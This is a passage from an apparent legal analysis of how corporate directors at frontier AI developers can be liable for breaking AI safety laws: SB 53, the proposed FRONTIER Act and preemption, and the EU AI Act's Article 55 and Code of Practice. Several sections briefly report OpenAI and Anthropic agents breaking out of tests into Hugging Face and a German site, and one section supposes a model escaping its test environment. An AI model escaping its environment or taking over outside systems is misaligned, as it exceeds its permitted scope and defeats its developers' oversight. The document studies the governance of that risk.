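Without such evidence, the case is difficult. Strine observed that independent directors have less reason than managers to put profits ahead of the law. He even doubted that Blankenship would have knowingly risked destroying a mine that the company needed for its profits. An AI developer's directors could also say that they would never have risked a catastrophe that could ruin the company. That defense would be weaker if they had knowingly skipped a required test, because directors can believe that a model is safe and still know that releasing it breaks the law.

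### Technical violations

Companies subject to detailed rules will sometimes break them, and Delaware courts do not treat every known shortcoming as disloyalty. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, agreed in 2017 to a federal order about how it advertised credit scores and enrolled customers in paid subscriptions. It also paid a $3 million penalty and set aside $13.9 million for customers. The regulator later accused the company of violating the order, and a shareholder suit alleged that the directors had allowed the violations for profit.

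Will (2024) dismissed the suit in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*, writing, "Imperfect compliance is not bad faith." The remaining disputes were over points such as whether TransUnion could write "may not" instead of "not likely," and whether a heading in 19.63-point type should have been in 24-point type. The directors knew that the regulator disagreed with TransUnion, but they had received regular reports on the company's efforts to comply and had relied on advice from an outside lawyer who used to work for the regulator.

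Will reserved the most serious kind of oversight claim for deliberate violations that are "meaningful—not trifling or technical" and involve laws central to the company's business. This seems narrower than Glasscock's statement in *Kandell*, which covers any knowing violation of positive law. The difference may matter little in practice, since trivial violations rarely cost a company enough to justify a lawsuit.

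Under the AI laws, leaving the list of supported languages out of a transparency report is a technical violation. Releasing a model without a promised safeguard against biological weapons is not merely technical, even though California's maximum penalty is the same for both. Repeatedly failing to send the state's regulators summaries of the risks from internal use is harder to classify. Each summary is only a document, but the state may have no other way to learn about a dangerous model that the company has not released.

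### Honest disagreement about what the law requires

Directors may also act in good faith if they think the company is obeying the law but a regulator disagrees. Qualcomm, which makes mobile phone chips and licenses the patents behind them, agreed in 2009 to pay a competitor $891 million over four years to settle a lawsuit that included antitrust claims. Later that year, South Korea fined it $208 million for abusing its market power, and Japan ordered it to change its licensing practices. In 2015, Qualcomm paid China a fine of about $975 million. Shareholders argued that the board should have treated the earlier cases as red flags.

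The board had responded mainly with lobbying and public relations. It maintained that Qualcomm's practices were legal, and the company challenged the South Korean and Japanese decisions. Montgomery-Reeves dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not shown that the directors responded in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed for the same reasons, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal Of Caremark Action* (2017).

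Massey's managers had argued with their regulators too, but they thought their own way of running a safe mine was better than what the law required, whereas Qualcomm's directors disputed only how the law applied to their company. Massey's guilty pleas to crimes also made it much harder for its directors to claim they thought the company was obeying the law.

An AI developer's board can rely on the Qualcomm decision if it honestly believes that a promise in the company's framework does not apply to a particular model. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether such a promise applied. The board cannot rely on the decision if the directors agree that the promise applies but consider keeping it a waste of time.

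The two can be hard to tell apart, because a company can usually find a lawyer to defend a convenient reading. Directors are in a much better position if they get legal advice before the release, give the lawyer all the facts and can explain why they believed the advice. If a court then rejects the company's reading and the directors carry on as before, they can no longer credibly claim an honest disagreement.

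### The Facebook privacy settlement

In the closest technology case, Facebook, now called Meta, agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012 to get users' permission before sharing their data. Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) reports that the FTC fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for violating that agreement. The fine followed revelations that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained and used Facebook users' information.

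Shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other directors and officers, alleging that Facebook had repeatedly violated the agreement, including by selling user data to business partners, according to WHYY's *Settlement reached in investors’ lawsuit against Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*. They wanted the defendants to reimburse the company for the fine and other legal costs, a total they estimated at $8 billion or more.

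The trial began on July 16, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes it as the first trial of a Caremark claim. The parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to testify, and the court approved the $190 million settlement in April 2026. The money goes to Meta, and at least some of it comes from insurers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

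The settlement does not establish that the directors knowingly broke the law. It was less than 4 percent of the FTC's fine, which suggests that even a strong case may cost directors much less than their company lost. But the suit lasted for years and the company's leaders nearly had to testify in public, which many directors would badly want to avoid.

Facebook's agreement resembles a frontier AI framework because both make a company's promises legally binding. But an AI developer's shareholders would have a harder case in one respect. Facebook's fine alone cost the company billions of dollars, whereas California's penalty for breaking a framework would barely affect a large developer. The shareholders would have little to recover unless the developer suffered some other loss, such as a major settlement with victims.

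The shareholders also accused the board of agreeing to the $5 billion settlement with the FTC partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. If so, paying the penalty was itself disloyal. Directors may settle with a regulator, but they have to do it for the company's benefit, not to protect a colleague.

### Changing the promise before breaking it

An AI developer can change its framework without a regulator's consent, an option Facebook did not have under its agreement with the FTC. Suppose the directors remove the six-week test from the framework on March 1, release the model on March 2, and publish the change with an honest explanation by the end of the month. The company has probably obeyed SB 53, and a court would probably treat the release as a business decision.

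If the company releases the model on March 2 and amends the framework on March 10, it has broken the law, and the later amendment would not undo the violation. Directors who knew the company had promised to run the test would have chosen to break that promise. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements, so the company would create a second problem if it said new evidence had made the test unnecessary when it had really skipped the test because of a rival's launch.

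The public faces the same danger from the untested model in both cases. Delaware law treats the directors differently because California forbids a developer to break a promise but allows it to withdraw one. The distinction matters in practice because withdrawing the promise hurts the company. Customers, employees, investors and the attorney general can all see that it has dropped a safety test. A board that would rather risk a $1 million penalty than announce the change is probably trying to avoid that publicity, and shareholders could use its secrecy as further evidence of bad faith.

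## Whether the duty survives federal preemption

Only state law makes the promises in a developer's frontier AI framework binding, and the Trump administration has spent the past year trying to get rid of state AI laws. If Congress preempted (overrode) SB 53 without replacing it, a developer could break its framework without violating any AI statute.

Federal preemption is unlikely to eliminate Delaware's oversight duty, because the duty applies to corporations in every industry and nobody in Congress appears to want to abolish it. But shareholders usually win oversight cases only when they can point to a law the company broke, so directors' exposure depends heavily on which AI statutes survive preemption.

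### What an executive order can do

Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also expressly forbid states from regulating a subject. A court can block a state law that conflicts with federal law or violates the Constitution.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can direct the Justice Department to sue California, but developers have to obey SB 53 until a court blocks the law or Congress preempts it.

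Even a court victory may help only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. If one developer persuaded a court to block SB 53, its rivals might still have to comply.

### The administration's moves against state AI laws

In November 2025, President Trump demanded one federal standard for AI in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In Executive Order 14365, issued on December 11, he directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, which the Justice Department set up in January 2026. The order also called for a federal bill to preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy. The White House released a draft framework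 for such a bill in March, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

The department entered its first important case in April, when it intervened in support of xAI's lawsuit to block a Colorado law. The law addressed discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as whom to hire. Colorado's legislature rewrote it in May, before any court had ruled on it. The case therefore set no precedent on preemption, but it suggests that a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law without a judgment.

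In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed the policy statement that the order had requested on when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. SB 53 is an unlikely target because it doesn't regulate the outputs that models give users, and a policy statement is only an agency's view of the law.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. A challenger's best argument might be the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required reports on how platforms moderated hate speech and misinformation. The same reasoning could threaten the AI laws' publication duties, but it would be much weaker against the duty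 to comply with a framework, because installing a filter the company promised isn't speech.

### The duties in the FRONTIER Act

Congress is the more serious threat to the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace all three frontier developer laws.

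In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more focused successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on July 23.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows most of its structure from the state laws, including the duty to write, publish and comply with a framework. It differs on several points that matter to directors:

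| | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for the framework | A list of topics | Federal regulations |
| Outside review | Compliance audits in Illinois from 2028 | Annual compliance audits, plus reviews of whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate |
| Reporting a loss of control that injures nobody | Only if the model seriously deceived its developer | Always |
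| False statements | Any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Knowing misstatements in transparency reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |

The federal bill would substantially change incident reporting. The Hugging Face break-in apparently fell outside SB 53 because nobody was hurt, but under the federal bill OpenAI would probably have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of its agents. Developers would also have to report the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody had used them yet.

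The bill comes closest to setting a safety standard in its rules for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire a government-licensed assessor, which would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and assessors would have to guess at both. For example, a model that would bring society $20 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm would pass, because the expected harm is $10 billion. At a 3 percent chance, the expected harm would be $30 billion and the model would fail.

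A developer that failed this test would not automatically break the law. It would have two weeks to tell the assessor what it had done or planned to do about the recommended corrections, and a month to report to the Commerce Department. The bill penalizes developers that refuse access or skip these reports, but sets no penalty for inadequate safeguards themselves. However, it directs the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could create a legal duty to fix inadequate safeguards.

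Without such rules, the assessor's finding would mainly matter as evidence. Directors who received a signed opinion that the company's safeguards were inadequate could hardly dismiss it as a yellow flag. But if they disagreed with it after a serious discussion and the company filed its reports, they could still argue that they made a lawful business decision.

They would have no such freedom after an emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the department could suspend its release, development or even internal use. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a purely financial calculation might still favor disobedience. But anyone, including a director, who willfully violated the order or willfully directed someone else to violate it could go to prison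 for up to ten years.

### What the FRONTIER Act would preempt

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause is meant to block.

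The bill's text is less clear than the summary. California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't "new" because they predate the federal law. Developers would reply that a ban on enforcing state laws must cover laws that already exist, and that "new" means anything beyond the federal requirements. The developers have the better argument, but the sponsors could have avoided the dispute by naming the three statutes in the bill.

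The three areas also leave out the duty to comply with a framework. California could argue that this duty survives because it concerns what a developer does, not what it discloses. That result would be odd, though, because California could no longer make developers publish the framework they had to follow. A court might well conclude that Congress meant the federal framework to replace the state one entirely.

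SB 53's requirement that employees' safety reports reach the directors every quarter has a better chance of surviving preemption, because it concerns reporting inside the company. It would also be more valuable under the FRONTIER Act than it is now. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

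The bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so it could continue. Delaware's law on directors' duties is also a general law, so shareholders could still bring oversight claims over violations of the federal statute.

### Competing proposals and the new Congress

Supporters want to spare developers from following different rules in every state. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, calling the bill "targeted" and praising its uniform standards. This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for most AI regulation, because New York and Illinois largely copied California. It will get stronger if California starts setting its own safety standards.

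Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported that under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could block a model first and defend the order afterward. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. After safety advocates criticized it, the company said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

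A third proposal would let stronger state laws stand. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published it as an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Federal law would set a minimum, and a developer would have to meet whichever standard was stricter.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects its members to want heavier regulation but notes that a bill would have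 to survive a presidential veto. Jung similarly argues that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise.

### If the state laws stand

All three state laws will most likely be in force for at least the first months of 2027. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, and no pending case or bill seems likely to stop them before then. Boards should therefore expect to oversee compliance with all three.

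Directors have no excuse for ignoring a law in force just because its political future is uncertain. Suppose a developer delays hiring compliance staff for New York because its lobbyists expect Congress to preempt the RAISE Act, and it then misses an incident-reporting deadline. Shareholders would have a much stronger case against directors who knew the company wouldn't be able to file on time and accepted that than against directors who were merely careless in trusting a bad forecast.

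### If federal duties replace the state laws

Replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act would probably give directors more to oversee. They would receive more incident reports, and the largest developers' boards would have to deal with the assessors' findings. Federal minimum requirements, like the state standards California is considering, could also stop a board from deleting an inconvenient promise.

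The transition could be much riskier. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal framework duty would begin a year later. Suppose the president signs the bill unchanged on March 1, 2027, and courts hold that it displaces all three state laws. California would immediately lose its power to enforce the framework duty. The Commerce Department would have until August 28 to issue minimum requirements, and developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish and follow a federal framework. The adequacy reviews would start even later, a year after the department licensed the first assessor able to take on the work.

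The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned about this kind of gap in June, before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill. It argued that preemption is quick to enact, while the evaluation methods and qualified assessors that should replace state law will take years to develop.

During that year, a developer could skip a safety test it had promised without violating the state or federal framework duty. The federal transparency-report requirement would already apply, so the developer could not knowingly make the false claim in a report that it had run the test. Apart from that, its directors would be in much the same position as SolarWinds' directors, subject to disclosure rules but no binding safety promise. Congress could easily fix this by keeping state law in force until the federal duties begin.

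### If the state laws fall with nothing in their place

Congress could also preempt the state laws without creating any federal duties, or courts could strike those laws down. Catastrophic risk would then again be mostly a business risk. Shareholders could still cite *Marchand* to argue that directors need a reporting system for a danger that could destroy the company. But they could not point to an AI safety statute the company had broken, and the SolarWinds decision shows how badly that would weaken their case.

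Even after federal preemption, a developer that advertised a safeguard it didn't have could still be liable under consumer protection and securities law, which forbid many false statements. It probably would not be liable for quietly dropping a safeguard it had never advertised.

Shareholders could also still challenge the directors' past conduct. If the directors knowingly let the company violate SB 53 in October 2026, they acted in bad faith then, whatever Congress does in 2027. But a preemption law that barred California from collecting the penalty would leave shareholders with little to recover, unless the violation had caused some other loss.

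### Stopping compliance with a law the board thinks is invalid

Directors can disagree honestly with a regulator about what a law requires, as Qualcomm's directors did. It is harder to justify ignoring a law because they think it is invalid. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether an AI developer's directors could do this in good faith, so the answer probably depends on why they believe the law no longer binds the company:

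- **They rely on Executive Order 14365.** This is a very weak defense. The order doesn't repeal any state law, and any competent lawyer would tell them so.
- **They expect a court to strike the law down.** This isn't much better. A director who thinks SB 53 will probably fall next year also knows that it is in force today. Delaware courts expect directors who dislike a law to try to change it while the company obeys it.
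- **Congress has passed a preemption clause, and their lawyers have concluded that it covers the law.** This could well be good faith, even if a court later disagrees. If the FRONTIER Act passed, directors could reasonably rely on careful advice about what "new substantive obligations" means.

If a board thinks a law is unconstitutional, it is safer for the company to keep complying and ask a federal court to block the law. A large developer can meet the AI laws' paperwork duties cheaply, so its directors would struggle to explain why they couldn't wait for a ruling. The best case for stopping compliance before a ruling is a First Amendment claim, because a company can't take back a document it has published. Even then, a judge can temporarily block the law while the case continues.

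A temporary injunction may not fully protect the company. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court left open whether a state can punish a company for what it did under an injunction that a higher court later reverses, and the justices disagreed on the answer. The company might therefore face penalties, but its directors would have a strong argument that they acted in good faith because they relied on a court order.

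### Whether the board must follow the uncertainty

The oversight duty doesn't require directors to predict what Congress will do. A wrong guess about the FRONTIER Act's chances is an ordinary business mistake, even if the company spends $20 million preparing for federal assessments that never happen.

Directors need a reliable way to learn which laws currently bind the company. Someone, probably the general counsel, should tell the board when a law takes effect, when a court blocks it and whether the ruling covers the company. The board also needs to hear about any plan to stop complying before management carries it out. An employee who reads a headline about preemption and cancels the quarterly summaries to California could put the company in violation. If the board had not arranged to track these changes, shareholders could cite the missed summaries in a reporting-system claim.

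## What the EU AI Act adds for American boards

Congress can displace SB 53 but not the EU AI Act. Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta therefore have to obey the Act as long as they offer their models in the EU.

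The Act also goes further than the state laws. California mostly requires developers to follow their own safety plans, while the EU requires the makers of the most capable models to reduce the risks even if they didn't commit to that in their plans.

### Which models carry systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk." Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Commission can update the criteria as the technology develops, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it considers the model equally capable.

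Unlike the state laws, the Act has no revenue threshold for these duties.

The Act's definition of systemic risk, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so harm that builds up across many separate conversations, which the state laws exclude, could well count.

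### The duty to mitigate

Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four main duties:

1. evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks
3. record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

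The second duty matters most to directors. As set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, it covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use, and it applies regardless of what the company has written.

California law lets a board avoid the six-week test for biological weapons risk by removing the test from the company's framework, but the EU AI Act still requires the company to evaluate the model and mitigate the risk. If the company does nothing else that would show whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, it has probably broken the EU law.

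The broad view of the oversight duty is therefore much easier to defend under EU law, because its supporters do not need to show that the framework contains a definite promise. That was the weakest step in their argument about SB 53.

Directors still have considerable discretion, because Article 55 does not say how far a developer must reduce a risk or which safeguards it must use. If experts advise that a cheaper filter works well enough and the board then chooses it, the board has probably made a business decision. A board can also avoid the duty by keeping a model off the EU market, though few large developers would want to give up those sales.

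### The Code's Safety and Security chapter

A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. It names four risks that they must always consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
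- harmful manipulation of people

A developer that signs the chapter must write a safety framework, as California also requires, but the Code is stricter about the framework's contents. The developer must define in advance what level of risk it will accept, and justify that choice. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also use independent outside evaluators, with limited exceptions. It must give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and send the office a report on each new model explaining why the risks are acceptable.

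The developer still sets its own risk limit, which could be a serious weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Under the EU Act, unlike California's SB 53, the AI Office can reject a company's limit as too lax, so a vague limit gives the company less protection.

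The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights law | 15 days |

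The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

These rules cover much more than the state laws do. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The difference already seems to matter. No developer appears to have reported a critical safety incident to California, but in September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

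### What the Code requires of the board

The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. It divides the work into four parts and describes an arrangement that it treats as sufficient:

- A board committee, such as the audit or risk committee, or a suitable independent body oversees how the company manages the risk.
- The executives who run research and product development are responsible for managing the risks their work creates.
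- Another senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work but does not run the business that creates the risk.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the system works and reports to the board or the independent body.

The board must also oversee whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Many developers' frameworks described nothing like this when Stelling and colleagues scored them. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so some may have had better arrangements than they described.

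The claim against Blue Bell's directors in *Marchand* survived a motion to dismiss partly because no board committee was responsible for food safety. A developer that follows the Code's example closely would have a strong defense against the same claim. But the Code also lets a company give the oversight role to an independent council outside the board, which might not satisfy a Delaware court. Under *Marchand*, directors should monitor a mission-critical risk themselves, so they would at least need regular reports from the council.

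### What signing the Code does

Signing the Code gives a developer an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act but, as the Code acknowledges, does not prove compliance. Under Article 55, only compliance with formal European standards creates a legal presumption that a developer has met the duties those standards cover.

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying it would restrict innovation. The first list included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed.

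Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Meta, which refused, has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance," which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may face more requests for information.

Whether to sign is therefore an ordinary business decision. Meta's directors could reasonably think the company can meet the Act's requirements more cheaply in its own way. They would have a serious problem only if they refused to sign and then made no effort to ensure the company had another way to comply.

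### Fines under Article 101

The Commission can fine a developer for violating the Act, giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, refusing it access to a model, or failing to carry out measures it has requested. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide revenue in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in every quarter of a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is roughly 11 days of revenue, compared with eight minutes for California's maximum penalty for one violation.

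Unlike California's penalty, a fine of several hundred million euros could justify a shareholder lawsuit by itself, even if nobody had been hurt.

Such a fine would not prove that directors acted in bad faith, because the Commission can fine companies for negligent violations as well as intentional ones. Suppose a company's safety team negligently underestimates a model's ability to escape from a test environment and gives the board a reassuring report. The company could owe a large fine, but directors who honestly relied on the report would probably owe nothing.

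### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the European Commission's procedural rules. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, including the same access the company's own employees have. In urgent cases, if the evidence at first sight shows a violation, it can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before it fines a company, it must send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply.

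The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification package, came into force on July 27. It mainly gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe. It also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. OpenAI, for example, will deal mainly with one regulator for both ChatGPT and the model behind it.

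The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, so receiving one is not much of a red flag for any one board.

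Later requests were more specific. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their models' break-ins, but the office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November, each company had received and answered two requests. The second asked how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU, and how the company had changed its risk assessments (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

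Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had already said in September that it was time for developers to "get their house in order." He also raised the possibility of withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic or fined either company under these rules. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, which could begin in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

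The companies' best defense may be that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, considers this exclusion very clear. But a Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply once a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market, and noted that Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

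The text supports arguments on both sides. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions," and breaking into a real company's database sounds like that. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The Commission would have a stronger case about any model that was already on sale in the EU during the tests, because the exclusion ends when a model reaches the market. It is equally unsettled whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

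Boards shouldn't wait for the answer. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic are never fined over the tests, their directors know that the Commission doubts whether the companies have properly assessed the risk of losing control of their models. If a released model later escapes in the same way, shareholders will ask what the directors did about those doubts.

### Whether EU law counts in a Delaware court

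Delaware courts look for a violation of positive law. The EU AI Act probably counts as positive law for this purpose, though no Delaware court appears to have decided the question.

The Qualcomm case is the most useful precedent, because the fine came from China and the alleged red flags included rulings in South Korea and Japan. The judge considered the directors' response to those rulings much as she would have considered their response to American ones, and she did not treat the laws' foreign origin as grounds for dismissal. The case gives only indirect support for counting foreign law, since she did not have to decide that question.

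*Metro Communication* also involved conduct abroad, because the bribes were for government permits for a business in Brazil. It is weaker evidence, since American law also forbids bribing foreign officials.

The reasoning behind the oversight duty applies to foreign law too, because a €500 million fine does a company the same damage whether EU or US regulators impose it. The test for bad faith refers to "applicable positive law," and the EU AI Act applies to a developer that chooses to sell in Europe.

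Directors might invoke an old rule that American courts do not enforce other countries' penal laws. That argument should fail, because shareholders would be asking the court to make the directors compensate the company for breaching their duties under Delaware law, not to collect the EU's fine.

A real conflict between American and EU law would be a better defense. Suppose the Commission demands access to a model's weights, but the company's lawyers conclude that American export controls forbid sharing them. Directors who look for a compromise and then choose in good faith which law to obey have not been disloyal, even if the Commission fines the company.

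Proving that the directors knew about a violation may be harder than showing that their oversight duty covers EU law. Whether a developer has adequately mitigated the risk of losing control of a model is a much harder question than the one FXCM's directors faced. Until the Commission takes a position, directors can usually say that they thought the company's safeguards were adequate.

If the Commission formally orders a developer to add a particular safeguard by June 1, the directors can hardly claim not to know what the law requires. The developer can challenge the order in the EU's courts, but it must normally comply in the meantime unless a court suspends the order.

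### Whether breaking the Code breaks the law

The Code is voluntary, so a developer that breaks it does not automatically break the Act. But the Code describes ways to meet the Act's binding duties, so a breach will often be evidence that the developer has also broken the law. The strength of that evidence depends on which commitment the developer broke.

Suppose a signatory learns that thieves have stolen a model's weights and reports the theft after eight days. It has missed the Code's five-day deadline, but the Act requires a report only "without undue delay." If the company spent the extra days working out what the thieves had taken, it may well have obeyed the Act.

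Suppose the company's own assessment finds that a model poses an unacceptable risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, and the company releases it in Europe without further safeguards. The company would have broken the Code's rule against proceeding, and almost certainly the Act's duty to mitigate. Directors who had read the assessment and approved the release would have great difficulty defending themselves.

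A signatory without a board committee to oversee systemic risk may still comply with the Act, because Article 55 does not mention boards. But shareholders could cite the missing committee in a reporting-system claim, since the company had agreed that someone should oversee systemic risk and then assigned nobody to do it.

Article 55 of the Act requires AI developers to mitigate systemic risk whether or not they sign the Code. A developer's directors could argue that the Code, like the guidance in the SolarWinds case, is not binding, but the Article 55 duty weakens that argument. Shareholders would therefore do better to base their claim on the Act and use the Code to show what compliance normally involves.

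A commitment from the Code can become binding in two other ways. First, if a developer offers to take particular measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision. The developer would then be in much the same position as Facebook after its agreement with the FTC. Second, if a developer uses a single framework for both the EU and SB 53, California can enforce any promise the developer copies from the Code, even if the Commission never acts on it.

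## The duty to obey the law in German and French company law

Delaware directors who carelessly let their company breach Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers to mitigate systemic risk, usually pay no damages, because shareholders have to prove bad faith. In Germany and France, directors can be liable for carelessness alone. Neither country's company law governs the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic, but French law governs those of Mistral AI. The comparison also helps distinguish the duties the AI statutes impose from the effect of Delaware's bad-faith requirement on directors' liability.

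### The legality duty

A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the management board. Section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act requires management board members to use "the due care of a prudent manager faithfully complying with the relevant duties," in the English translation hosted by the legal publisher juris. Section 116 applies the same standard to the supervisory board.

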